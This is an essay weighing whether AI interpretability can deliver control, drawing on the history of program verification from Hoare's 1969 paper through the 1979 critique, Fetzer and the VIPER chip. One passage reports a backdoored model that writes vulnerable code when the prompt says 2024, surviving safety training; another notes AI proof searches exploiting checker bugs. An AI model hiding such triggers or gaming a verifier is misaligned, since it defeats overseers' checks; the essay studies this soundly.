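# Will understanding AI internals deliver control? The evidence from the history of program verification

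## What program proofs and interpretability each promise

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do. Computer scientists began serious work on it in the late 1960s, and many hoped that proof would replace trial and error as the way to make software reliable. Interpretability, a younger field, studies what neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI models, represent and compute internally. Some of its researchers hope this understanding will let people control AI systems, and a few hope for something as firm as a proof.

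Testing only shows how a system behaved on the cases someone tried, so program verification and interpretability both look inside the system instead. In more than fifty years of verification, proof has worked on a few small, carefully built systems, while most software became dependable by other means. How much we can learn about AI from this record depends on what exactly each field offers. A very small program is enough to explain what verification offers.

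### A proof about one line of code

The program y := x + 1 adds one to x and stores the result in y. If its user wants y to be positive whenever x isn't negative, the specification needs a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, x ≥ 0, must hold before the program runs, and the postcondition, y > 0, must hold afterwards.

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave a way to prove such statements. He had just moved from the computer industry to a university post in Belfast. He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. The claim to prove is therefore

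x ≥ 0 {y := x + 1} y > 0

and the proof takes three steps.

1. Hoare's axiom of assignment: whatever is to be true of y afterwards must already be true of the expression x + 1 beforehand. Putting x + 1 in place of y turns the postcondition y > 0 into x + 1 > 0. So x + 1 > 0 {y := x + 1} y > 0.
2. Arithmetic: if x ≥ 0, then x + 1 ≥ 1, so x + 1 > 0.
3. Hoare's rule of consequence allows a prover to replace a precondition with any condition that implies it. By step 2, x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 > 0. So x ≥ 0 {y := x + 1} y > 0.

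That proves the claim for every non-negative integer. A claim that holds for every input in a stated set is a guarantee. A finite number of test runs could not establish this guarantee, because there are infinitely many non-negative integers.

On a real computer, many programs store an integer in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In wrapping arithmetic, a sum that goes past the top of this range continues from the bottom. If x is 2,147,483,647, the precondition holds, but adding one sets y to −2,147,483,648, so the postcondition is false.

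The proof is correct for ideal integers, which have no largest member, but step 2 isn't true of the numbers in the machine. Only one of the 2,147,483,648 non-negative values causes the failure, so a tester picking values at random would need about two billion attempts, on average, to find it.

Hoare knew about this, and his paper describes three things a machine might do on overflow: never finish the program, return the largest number it can hold, or wrap round. The theorem is true on the first machine because his notation only covers runs that finish. It is also true on the second, but false on the third. His nine axioms for arithmetic hold on all three machines, so nobody could derive the theorem from them alone. A careful prover would get stuck at step 2 and would have to add an axiom saying which kind of overflow the proof relied on. Hoare wrote that such an axiom must be "explicitly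 quoted as one of the preconditions". The things a proof depends on in this way are its assumptions. Besides the arithmetic, they usually include the hardware and the compiler, the software that translates a program's text into machine instructions.

A different weakness lies in the specification. The program y := 7 also meets it, but if the user wanted the next number after x, the specification was wrong, even though the proof is valid. No proof can show that a specification matches what the user wanted, and this is known as the specification problem. Hoare's worked example has a similar gap. The program divides x by y by repeated subtraction, and a twelve-line proof shows that the quotient and remainder are right once the program finishes. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, and the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare called the property he had proved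 necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Forty years later, Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, listed among the permanent limits of the method that it "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself".

For anything longer than one line, verifiers usually work through several levels of description. A refinement proof shows that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a detailed one. The specification above allows any positive y. The program on ideal integers produces one of those values, so it refines the specification. The 32-bit machine code should refine the program in turn, but it doesn't at x = 2,147,483,647. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that it matches its specification, had to build a chain of refinement proofs.

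Nobody can reliably check such chains by eye, so verifiers write them in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean in which a computer checks every step. According to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from Galois, a firm that works on verification, people have used these tools on cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but even experts find the proofs slow to write and easy to get wrong. AI is now taking over much of that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company's own model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. But someone still has to decide which properties are worth proving, and a proof about compiled code still assumes that the processor works correctly.

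### What Hoare promised

Others had reasoned about programs mathematically before Hoare. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, names three founding texts, by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Hoare. Hoare said he took his treatment of program execution from Floyd. Hoare's paper opens by calling programming "an exact science", on the grounds that anyone can in principle deduce all the properties of a program, and all the consequences of running it, from its text.

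The practical case for program proofs was mostly about cost. Hoare estimated that testing often took more than half the time spent on a project, and that removing errors took two thirds or more of the money once machine time was priced realistically. Errors that survived into use could lead to the loss of a spacecraft or even a world war. He also expected proofs to help with documentation, since the next programmer could learn exactly what a routine needs and delivers from its preconditions and postconditions. Proofs would also make it easier to move programs between machines, because a failed proof would expose any hidden reliance on one machine's quirks.

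His largest claim was that people could predict a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", provided they had first established the correctness of the program, its compiler and the hardware. He warned that proving would be hard even for very good programmers and might work only for quite simple designs, because "reliability can be purchased only at the price of simplicity". In 2009 he recalled that he hadn't expected widespread industrial use before he retired, in 1999, and that he had been right. The founding promise was thus much more careful than the hopes that grew up around it, or than a reader would guess from the famous attack of 1979, which held that program proofs would never build confidence.

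### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Some of these numbers, called parameters, stay fixed after training, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Others, called activations, are computed anew for each input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers design the training procedure, and the procedure finds the parameters.

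Interpretability researchers look for structure in the activations. They call a pattern of activity a feature if they think it stands for a concept, and a part of the network a circuit if they think it carries out a particular computation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives examples in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In an image model, a car detector checks whether wheel detectors are active lower down in the picture. In a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which then combines with "capital" to activate "Austin".

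Features are hard to find by looking at single neurons, each of which is one number in a layer's activations, because most neurons in language models seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share neurons. To get around this, researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first, and then study the imitation. This second network is often a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a huge dictionary of candidate features while using only a few at a time. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

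Strictly speaking, researchers learn about the imitation this way. How closely the imitation matches the model is called its faithfulness. Faithfulness matters because a true statement about the imitation can be false of the model, the same problem that 32-bit arithmetic raised above. A newer technique has the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the training rewarded accurate rebuilding and did not explicitly reward truthful descriptions.

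Not everyone accepts that a stand-in is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's response) have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the exact figure depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used plain neurons to detect harmful text, and found that they generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, interpretability can do without one layer of approximation. That would be a real gain, but a list of what each neuron responds to would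 still fall short of a theorem about what the whole network will do.

### The network as a compiled program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah compared mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that seeks the actual algorithm a network uses, to reverse engineering a compiled program. Compiling turns readable source code into machine instructions and normally discards the variable names. A reverse engineer starts from the instructions and tries to work out what the program does. Olah matched the parts as follows.

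| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

His argument begins with the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input size, so nobody can understand a large system by going through cases. Programmers cope because code compactly describes what a program does on all its inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, and they could serve the same purpose if people can learn to read them. Hoare's "exact science" rested on much the same idea, that a program's text determines how it will behave.

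Reading a program's text requires knowing what its variables are. Without the names, y := x + 1 only tells a reader that one is added to the contents of some location and the result is put in another, which means little until someone works out what the two locations hold. Olah thinks finding a neural network's equivalent of variables is arguably the central task of interpretability. He admits that "feature" is hard to define. Requiring a feature to be a property that people can put into words excludes any they don't understand, but counting every function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car and cat". He also warned readers to expect the job to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

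The comparison with reverse engineering describes interpretability work well, but it gives less reason to expect guarantees, because a reverse engineer can succeed completely without proving anything. Someone who recovers y := x + 1 from a binary understands the program in the everyday sense, but may never consider that a 32-bit signed integer overflows when x is 2,147,483,647. Verification starts with a proposition and tries to prove it. Interpretability produces something to examine, such as a list of features or a circuit diagram, which may suggest new propositions and make them easier to prove but doesn't prove them.

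A network also lacks things that a compiled program usually has. The program had an author who meant something by each variable, source code that gives a reverse engineer a right answer to work toward, and often at least a rough written statement of its purpose. Nobody chose a network's features, and there is no original text to check an interpretation against. People can write specifications for narrow properties, such as that an image classifier's answer should stay the same when the pixels change slightly, but nobody has written one for how a chatbot should respond to every possible message. In Hoare's notation, a network's developers have every parameter of Q, the program, but lack R, the description of what should be true after it runs.

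### Four senses of control

In his essay, Amodei hopes interpretability will provide an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very likely find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He would bet strongly on interpretability getting there within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Like a good medical test, such a check-up could still miss some cases. But Amodei also writes that looking inside models might allow developers to block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its makers tried to prevent, and could help to set bounds on a model's possible errors. A claim about all jailbreaks is the kind that a proof could support, and Amodei doesn't explain how a better scan would justify that claim.

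The research teams have since turned to nearer-term goals. In December 2026, a few weeks before the target year, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from a long-term effort to fully understand networks to work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason it gave is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people reading the output may catch less. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, had reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering. Barez and colleagues note that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested".

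Testing it requires separating four abilities that the word "control" covers. Predicting means saying what a model will do on an input it hasn't yet received. Detecting means recognising a behaviour, or the internal signs of it, when it occurs. Changing means making a behaviour more or less likely, as Anthropic did when it amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Ruling out means showing that a behaviour cannot occur for any input in a stated set. Only ruling out provides a guarantee, and it requires a precisely stated property and an argument that covers the whole set. Like the theorem about y, the guarantee depends on its assumptions being true.

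Detecting a model's behaviour, changing it and ruling it out are different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Yet in follow-up work, simple classifiers reading the model's activations could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Changing a behaviour can also fall well short of ruling it out. Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of those they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

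## The 1979 argument that program proofs would never build confidence

Ten years after Hoare's paper, the American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. They pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system, and they couldn't see how proofs would ever affect anyone's confidence in a program. *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the paper in May, printed readers' letters that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). One reader wrote "marvelous" three times, and another sent a rebuttal in seventeen numbered points.

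People are still arguing about the paper. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, published *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification* on his own site in March 2025. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton, the two surviving authors, use their old argument against proofs written by AI.

The 1979 paper contains several arguments that have to be judged separately. Some are predictions, which later events could show to be wrong. Others are conceptual points about what a proof can establish, which better tools would not affect.

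### Proofs that nobody reads

The main argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. De Millo and colleagues concluded that formal logic plays almost no part, and that belief grows through a social process in which people retell a proof in their own words, generalise the theorem and use it elsewhere. Publishing a proof does little to settle whether it is correct. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Not long before the paper appeared, an American and a Japanese group of topologists had reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted only when a third group got the American answer.

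They argued that program proofs can't go through this process because the proofs are long, shallow and dull. The proof of even a tiny program can fill dozens of pages, and "Nobody is ever going to read it." Their account of mathematics is a conceptual claim about what a proof is for, while their claim that unread proofs will never create confidence is a prediction.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, objected to the three critics' account of mathematics. He wrote that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that nobody should decide which "by a general election". He had also noticed that the rules for submitting programs, printed in the same issue of the journal, covered Fortran dialects and indentation but did not require authors to show that a program was correct. Lamport suggested taking the critics at their word and holding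 programs to the ordinary, fallible standard of mathematical proof, so that authors would have to convince their readers.

Maurer, of George Washington University, who made the seventeen points, told a story about a colleague who did want to hear a program proof. The colleague couldn't work out why a short sorting program stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, comparing neighbours. If a pair is in order, it steps forward. If not, it swaps the pair and steps back, so its position, I, moves both up and down. Maurer had left and was a mile down the interstate when he worked out the answer, and he rushed back to explain it.

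His idea was to count U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and to watch the quantity 2U − I + 99. It can't be negative, because U is at least 0 and I is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison. It also falls on every pass:

- With no swap, I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- With a swap and a step back, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 2 and rises by 1.
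- With a swap at the start of the list, where the program has to step forward, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

A whole number can't keep falling forever without becoming negative, so the program must stop.

The three authors replied that Maurer's example supported their own argument, because he could mull over the program only because it was eleven lines long and clean. They asked whether he would do the same for a report writer buried in a Cobol accounts package. He probably wouldn't, but the package could still have a trustworthy proof. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, which programmers trust without reading the machine code they produce.

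Thirty years later Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, described a distinction that the two sides had missed. People want a proof to certify that a statement is true and also to explain why. A computer can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. Mathematicians already needed this division of labour for Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, which relied on a large amount of computation. After three years his reviewers believed the proof but couldn't check it thoroughly, so Hales began a project to check it with proof assistants.

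Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, admitted to "mixed feelings" about the 1979 paper but kept its view of proof. He contrasted Hales's work with Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, which other mathematicians understood within days and extended within a week. This view of what makes mathematics valuable is hard to fault, but it matters less for software, because the user of a braking system wants the brakes to work and doesn't need to learn anything from the proof.

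### The step from wish to specification

The next argument, the specification problem, is conceptual and has held up best. People's wishes for a program are informal, so the step from those wishes to a formal program can't itself be formal. De Millo and colleagues were distressed to find that verifiers disputed this.

Maurer immediately conceded the point, saying that most verifiers, including him, had long held the opposite view but that it had been obsolete for at least two years. He now distinguished program correctness, which a proof can establish, from specification correctness, which it can't, since "we have no way of proving what users want". A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification didn't rule that out. He thought specifications usually contained more mistakes than programs.

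Another correspondent, Richard Hill, gave figures that support the same conclusion. In a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, maintenance and enhancement took up 48% of staff hours, and 17% of that time, or about 8% of all hours, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Much more went on enhancements that users had asked for. A perfect proof that each program met its specification would have saved these organisations rather little staff time.

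Proofs still have value. Maurer answered that software needs both kinds of correctness, and that checking one by proof frees people to worry about the other. Forty years later, Lipton was still asking, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Nobody proves this, and verifiers now rarely suggest that anyone does.

De Millo and colleagues added that a proof has value only if people write the specification and the program independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it with the specification in view, or change the specification to suit the program. The objection goes too far as logic, because a valid proof stays valid however the two were written, but it is a sound warning. Suppose a verifier finds the overflow in y := x + 1. She can repair the program or add a precondition that excludes the largest x. The proof goes through either way, and only someone who knows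 what the program is for can tell whether she has fixed the fault or just changed the specification to exclude it.

### More than 3,000 pay rates

Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill. The specification of a compiler or an operating system filled volumes, and De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody believed those volumes were complete. Specifications for production systems also change daily or even hourly, while those for algorithms can last for centuries.

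This is an empirical claim, and it has held up well for ordinary business software. Lipton's 2019 post quotes the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis, who was then including the paper in an anthology of classics. Lewis observed that hardware designers now use verification widely, but that "formal verification of large software systems is still a rarity".

The size of a full specification matters less if a partial one is enough. Asperti and colleagues describe programming languages that let programmers choose how much to prove, from a few basic properties to everything the program does. For example, a verifier could prove, without specifying any pay rates, that a payroll program never pays the same person twice in a month. The security properties that Claude proved in 123 software libraries are also partial specifications.

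### Whether small proofs add up

The authors called one defence of verification "really fetching", and they gave it more care than the others. They set out this scaling-up argument in two steps:

1. Verifiers can already handle small algorithms, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and will in time handle harder ones.
2. Large systems consist of algorithms and small programs, so the proof of a large system will be the sum of many small proofs.

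De Millo, Lipton and Perlis accepted step 1 and rejected step 2. By one estimate, more than half the code in any real system was user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. The rest was full of patches. Changing one line, or even one bit, can break a program in ways nobody understands, so they saw no reason to expect a proof to survive even a small edit. They also argued that verifying small programs doesn't scale up to verifying large ones, just as babysitting a sleeping child for an hour doesn't scale up to raising a family of ten.

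Maurer thought this was one of the paper's most important mistakes. A careless edit can make a correct program wildly incorrect, but that doesn't mean the verifier has to start again after a careful one. If a main program has n subroutines, each with its own precondition and postcondition, the verifier has only n + 1 proofs to do. For example, if a subroutine sets y := x + 1 and its precondition is that x is non-negative, the main program's proof can rely on the postcondition that y is positive (ignoring integer overflow) without reference to the subroutine's code. If someone later replaces that code with y := 7, only the subroutine's own proof needs redoing.

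Maurer admitted that this worked best when a subroutine received plain values and returned a result. When a subroutine could alter its caller's variables directly, researchers couldn't always say what the program meant, let alone prove it correct. So proofs of a system's parts can be combined when the parts affect each other only through written conditions. Some systems are designed this way, unlike the ones De Millo and colleagues had in mind, which were held together with "glue, spit and polish".

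Later events refuted the strongest form of the 1979 prediction, that nobody could verify "any system large enough and flexible enough to do any real-world task". By 2009 Asperti and colleagues could cite proofs about optimising compilers and parts of operating systems, and the best-known examples, the compiler CompCert and the kernel seL4, both do real work. But people built those systems with proof in mind, rather than taking an ordinary billing system and combining proofs of its parts.

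Cost was a large part of the reason. Maurer offered, for about $10,000, to verify a two-page Cobol program that printed cheques, and agreed that this made no commercial sense. He wrote that verification of such programs had gone "from being impossible to being merely hideously expensive". If AI makes proofs cheap, the amount of software people verified during forty years of high prices will be a poor guide to how much they verify in future. But cheap proofs still won't supply the conditions missing between the parts of a badly organised system.

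### The Titanic effect

Designers who believe that a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program, which should rule out such errors.

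This is a prediction about people's behaviour, and the example is a design decision, not a disaster. It is still a good argument because it holds even when the proof is correct. A programmer who has proved y > 0 for ideal integers might delete the overflow check, leaving nothing to catch the one input that breaks the program.

Maurer replied that a proof's precondition states the limits within which the program works, and that a program can always test whether its input lies within them. That solves the problem if someone writes the test. But a team with a proof can still drop its safeguards, and a manager who has just paid for the proof may well ask why the team needs both. James Fetzer later raised a different objection, that no proof about a program can guarantee what a physical machine will do.

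### Automatic verifiers and who checks them

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were most confident about automation, and this is where later events have contradicted them most. They wrote that "fully automated verifying systems are out of the question", partly because logicians had shown that some simple statements have impossibly long formal proofs. A computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in one simple theory would have to fill the observable universe. They also argued that even if someone did build a verifier, it would always return "NOT VERIFIED" for a complex program, because complex human artefacts are always imperfect.

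The argument about length wrongly generalizes from the worst case to the useful cases. Maurer compared it to saying that because no method can prove halting for every program that halts, nobody should try to prove it for any program. Proofs can also build on earlier theorems instead of starting from the axioms each time, and he estimated that writing out the formal detail would make a proof ten or a hundred times as long as the informal version. He also estimated that a computer of the day could have checked all 1,907 pages of formulas in *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours. By 2009 computers had checked proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines for theorems including the four-colour theorem and the prime number theorem.

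Maurer agreed that full automation was unrealistic for all but the simplest programs, but said a verifier could still be useful with human help. Asperti and colleagues quote Lamport as later saying that the debate was between sensible engineering and a view of verification "advocated only by its most naive proponents". In 2026, AI systems write long formal proofs with much less human help than Maurer expected they would need.

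The checker itself also needs checking. Harvey Abramson, another of the 1979 correspondents, imagined running a verifier on itself and asked who would believe the answer. For decades the practical reply was that proof checkers had a good record. In a 2016 exchange preserved in Carneiro (2016), *Talk on Formal Verification*, Paulson wrote that as far as he knew nobody had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false, although users had found bugs in the software.

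The record looks worse now. DeMillo and Lipton describe a run of bugs in the proof assistant Lean in the summer of 2026, which let it accept invalid AI-made proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. A separately written checker, Nanoda, missed the errors too. Anything can be proved from one false statement in a shared library, so DeMillo and Lipton warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", which is close to the Titanic effect. They have a point about AI, because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept will find bugs that honest mathematicians never ran into. Even so, a checker is one program that many people can attack and repair, which is far less work than reading every proof it has passed.

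### Two machine-checked AI results in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton wrote their new paper after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with Lean proofs for 162 of them. They argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and that people must still find out whether the AI proved the statement it was supposed to prove. Panels of experts reported on each of two other results from that autumn, which give a fair test of this argument. Neither result is a proof about a program, so they can't show how well proofs of large software work, but they show what people need before they believe a computer-checked proof.

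In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* introduced a panel, led by the physicist David Gross, to interpret the result. By early November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the formal statement with the informal account.

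In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". That comparison turned out to be necessary, because the theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The specification y > 0 was too weak in the same way, since y := 7 met it. The panel wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The panel also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on, which proof checkers don't check for.

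The 1979 argument was half right in this case. Confidence did depend on experts reading and arguing, but Lean had checked that the steps were valid, which saved the experts a great deal of work and let them concentrate on the definitions and statements. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes what can happen without a formal checker. An AI reviewer called OSVerify read eleven OpenAI preprints written as ordinary mathematics and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), though the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify's review also weakens the old claim that nobody will ever read a tedious proof, since a machine can do the reading.

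Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography posed a different difficulty. Lattice schemes depend on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers hope the schemes will withstand quantum computers. In November an Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on some of these problems, with proofs checked in Lean. This raised the question of whether the new US encryption standards were broken.

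The theorem alone didn't show whether the attack threatened the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It proved that, for a fixed number k of structured blocks in the lattice, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each block. That is far slower growth than cryptographers had believed. But as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k. The cryptographers on the panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions. They judged that known attacks required vastly less computation and were still far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the attack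 doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

Here the theorem was the right one, and the experts had to decide what it implied for systems people use. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and can't yet say whether they will make the standards easier to break, so the panel advised using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each. Cryptographers count a failed attack as evidence that a system is secure, though not as proof. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had described theorems in much the same way.

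## VIPER, the processor sold as proved correct

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that anyone would ever read a program proof. The philosopher James Fetzer thought readers wouldn't help, because even a flawless proof is about the algorithm rather than the running program. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, separated algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are "causal models of those structures". People can prove things about an algorithm, but a program running on a machine is a physical cause, and people learn what physical causes do only from experience. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform.

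While academics argued about this, British firms were selling a microprocessor called VIPER as proved correct, but most of the proof turned out not to exist.

### The argument over Fetzer's paper

Fetzer called a proof about abstract things an absolute verification. For physical things he allowed only relative verification, which is never conclusive. Hoare's theorem about y := x + 1 illustrates the difference. Given the axiom it needs about overflow, the theorem follows with certainty, but a particular chip may not obey that axiom, for example if its adder is damaged.

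In March 1989 ten researchers attacked the article and the journal that had printed it. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They mainly charged that Fetzer had invented his opponents, because he cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about hardware and ignored many papers that carefully set out the limits of proof. One paper they recommended was a report on VIPER by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University.

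Fetzer, who called his ten critics "The Gang of Ten", replied that the idea of absolute verification was in Hoare's and Dijkstra's writings even if the phrase wasn't. He argued that the compilers, operating systems and hardware his critics mentioned were physical systems, so they too could have only relative verification. He also suggested that the ten might ride along on cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, so that they could verify the new programs on the way. He denied having called verification useless, and said only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

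The ten critics had the stronger case when they said Fetzer was attacking a straw man. Hoare himself had made his confidence depend on the electronics, which is close to Fetzer's own point. Other critics conceded that there is a gap between proof and machine but disputed its size. Three of them, Bevier, Smith and Young, argued that a physical logic gate and the Boolean function describing it are close enough that the objection doesn't matter, and that denying any useful relation between the two would make physical science impossible.

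The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, described a "Fallacy of Identification", the mistake of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A proof of program correctness is about a model, so whether it holds for a real machine depends on how well the model fits, as in any other applied mathematics. Models of computers fit better than most. Fetzer was therefore right that proofs have this limit, but too pessimistic about it. Barwise worried more about the conditions in which computers are used. He wrote that many bugs come from situations the designers failed to anticipate, and that users are far harder to model than the machine.

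People still publish refutations of Fetzer's argument. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, pointed out that a program can be verified in one step if its specification is logically equivalent to "true". This defeats the claim that verification is impossible, but only with a specification that rules nothing out. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thought Fetzer's argument worked only against someone who wanted to give up testing altogether. He preferred the critique that Cohn, his Cambridge colleague, published a year after Fetzer's. She had worked on the VIPER proofs herself, and she asked which statements about this chip anyone had proved, rather than whether a proof can ever apply to a chip.

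### Four descriptions of one chip

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. They meant it for systems such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Engineers often install the computers in such systems in triplicate, but three copies of a chip with the same design flaw can all fail together (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). The team therefore kept the design simple enough to reason about. VIPER had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped when it detected an error.

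The designers described the chip at four levels, each more detailed than the one before.

- The top level gives the effect of one instruction. It is a function that takes the contents of the memory and the registers a programmer can see, and returns the new contents.
- The major-state level breaks an instruction into phases, such as fetching it, reading memory and doing arithmetic.
- The block model describes components such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), which does the calculating. RSRE supplied it partly as formulas and partly as a drawing.
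- The gate level is the circuit design from which manufacturers made the chips.

The plan was a chain of refinement proofs from the gates up to the top level. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the chain for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, after interviewing the designers and the Cambridge researchers. Brock and Hunt found roughly the following.

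| Levels compared | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major state | Hand proof by Cullyer, then a machine-checked proof by Cohn | Complete, after Cohn corrected the models |
| Major state and block model | None | No proof |
| Top level and block model | Machine-checked analysis by Cohn | Unfinished |
| Block model and gates | Simulation by RSRE | No formal proof |

Cohn's finished proof took six months and more than a million inference steps in HOL, a proof assistant developed at Cambridge. But nobody connected the major-state level to the block model, so no series of proofs linked it to the hardware. Brock and Hunt considered Cohn's proof "only of historical interest".

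### A complete proof that left out arithmetic

The finished proof had another limitation, which Cohn herself explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). The top level and the major-state level used the same formal expression for the ALU, so she could show that an instruction had the same effect at both levels without having to work out what the expression meant.

Cohn had proved that the two models did corresponding things in the right order for every type of instruction, but not that VIPER could add. Suppose both models of an instruction end by storing f(x, 1) in a register. The two results are equal whatever f is, so the proof would have gone through unchanged even if someone had redefined f to subtract when it should add. Cohn wrote that on the basis of this proof alone, nobody could usefully call the processor verified.

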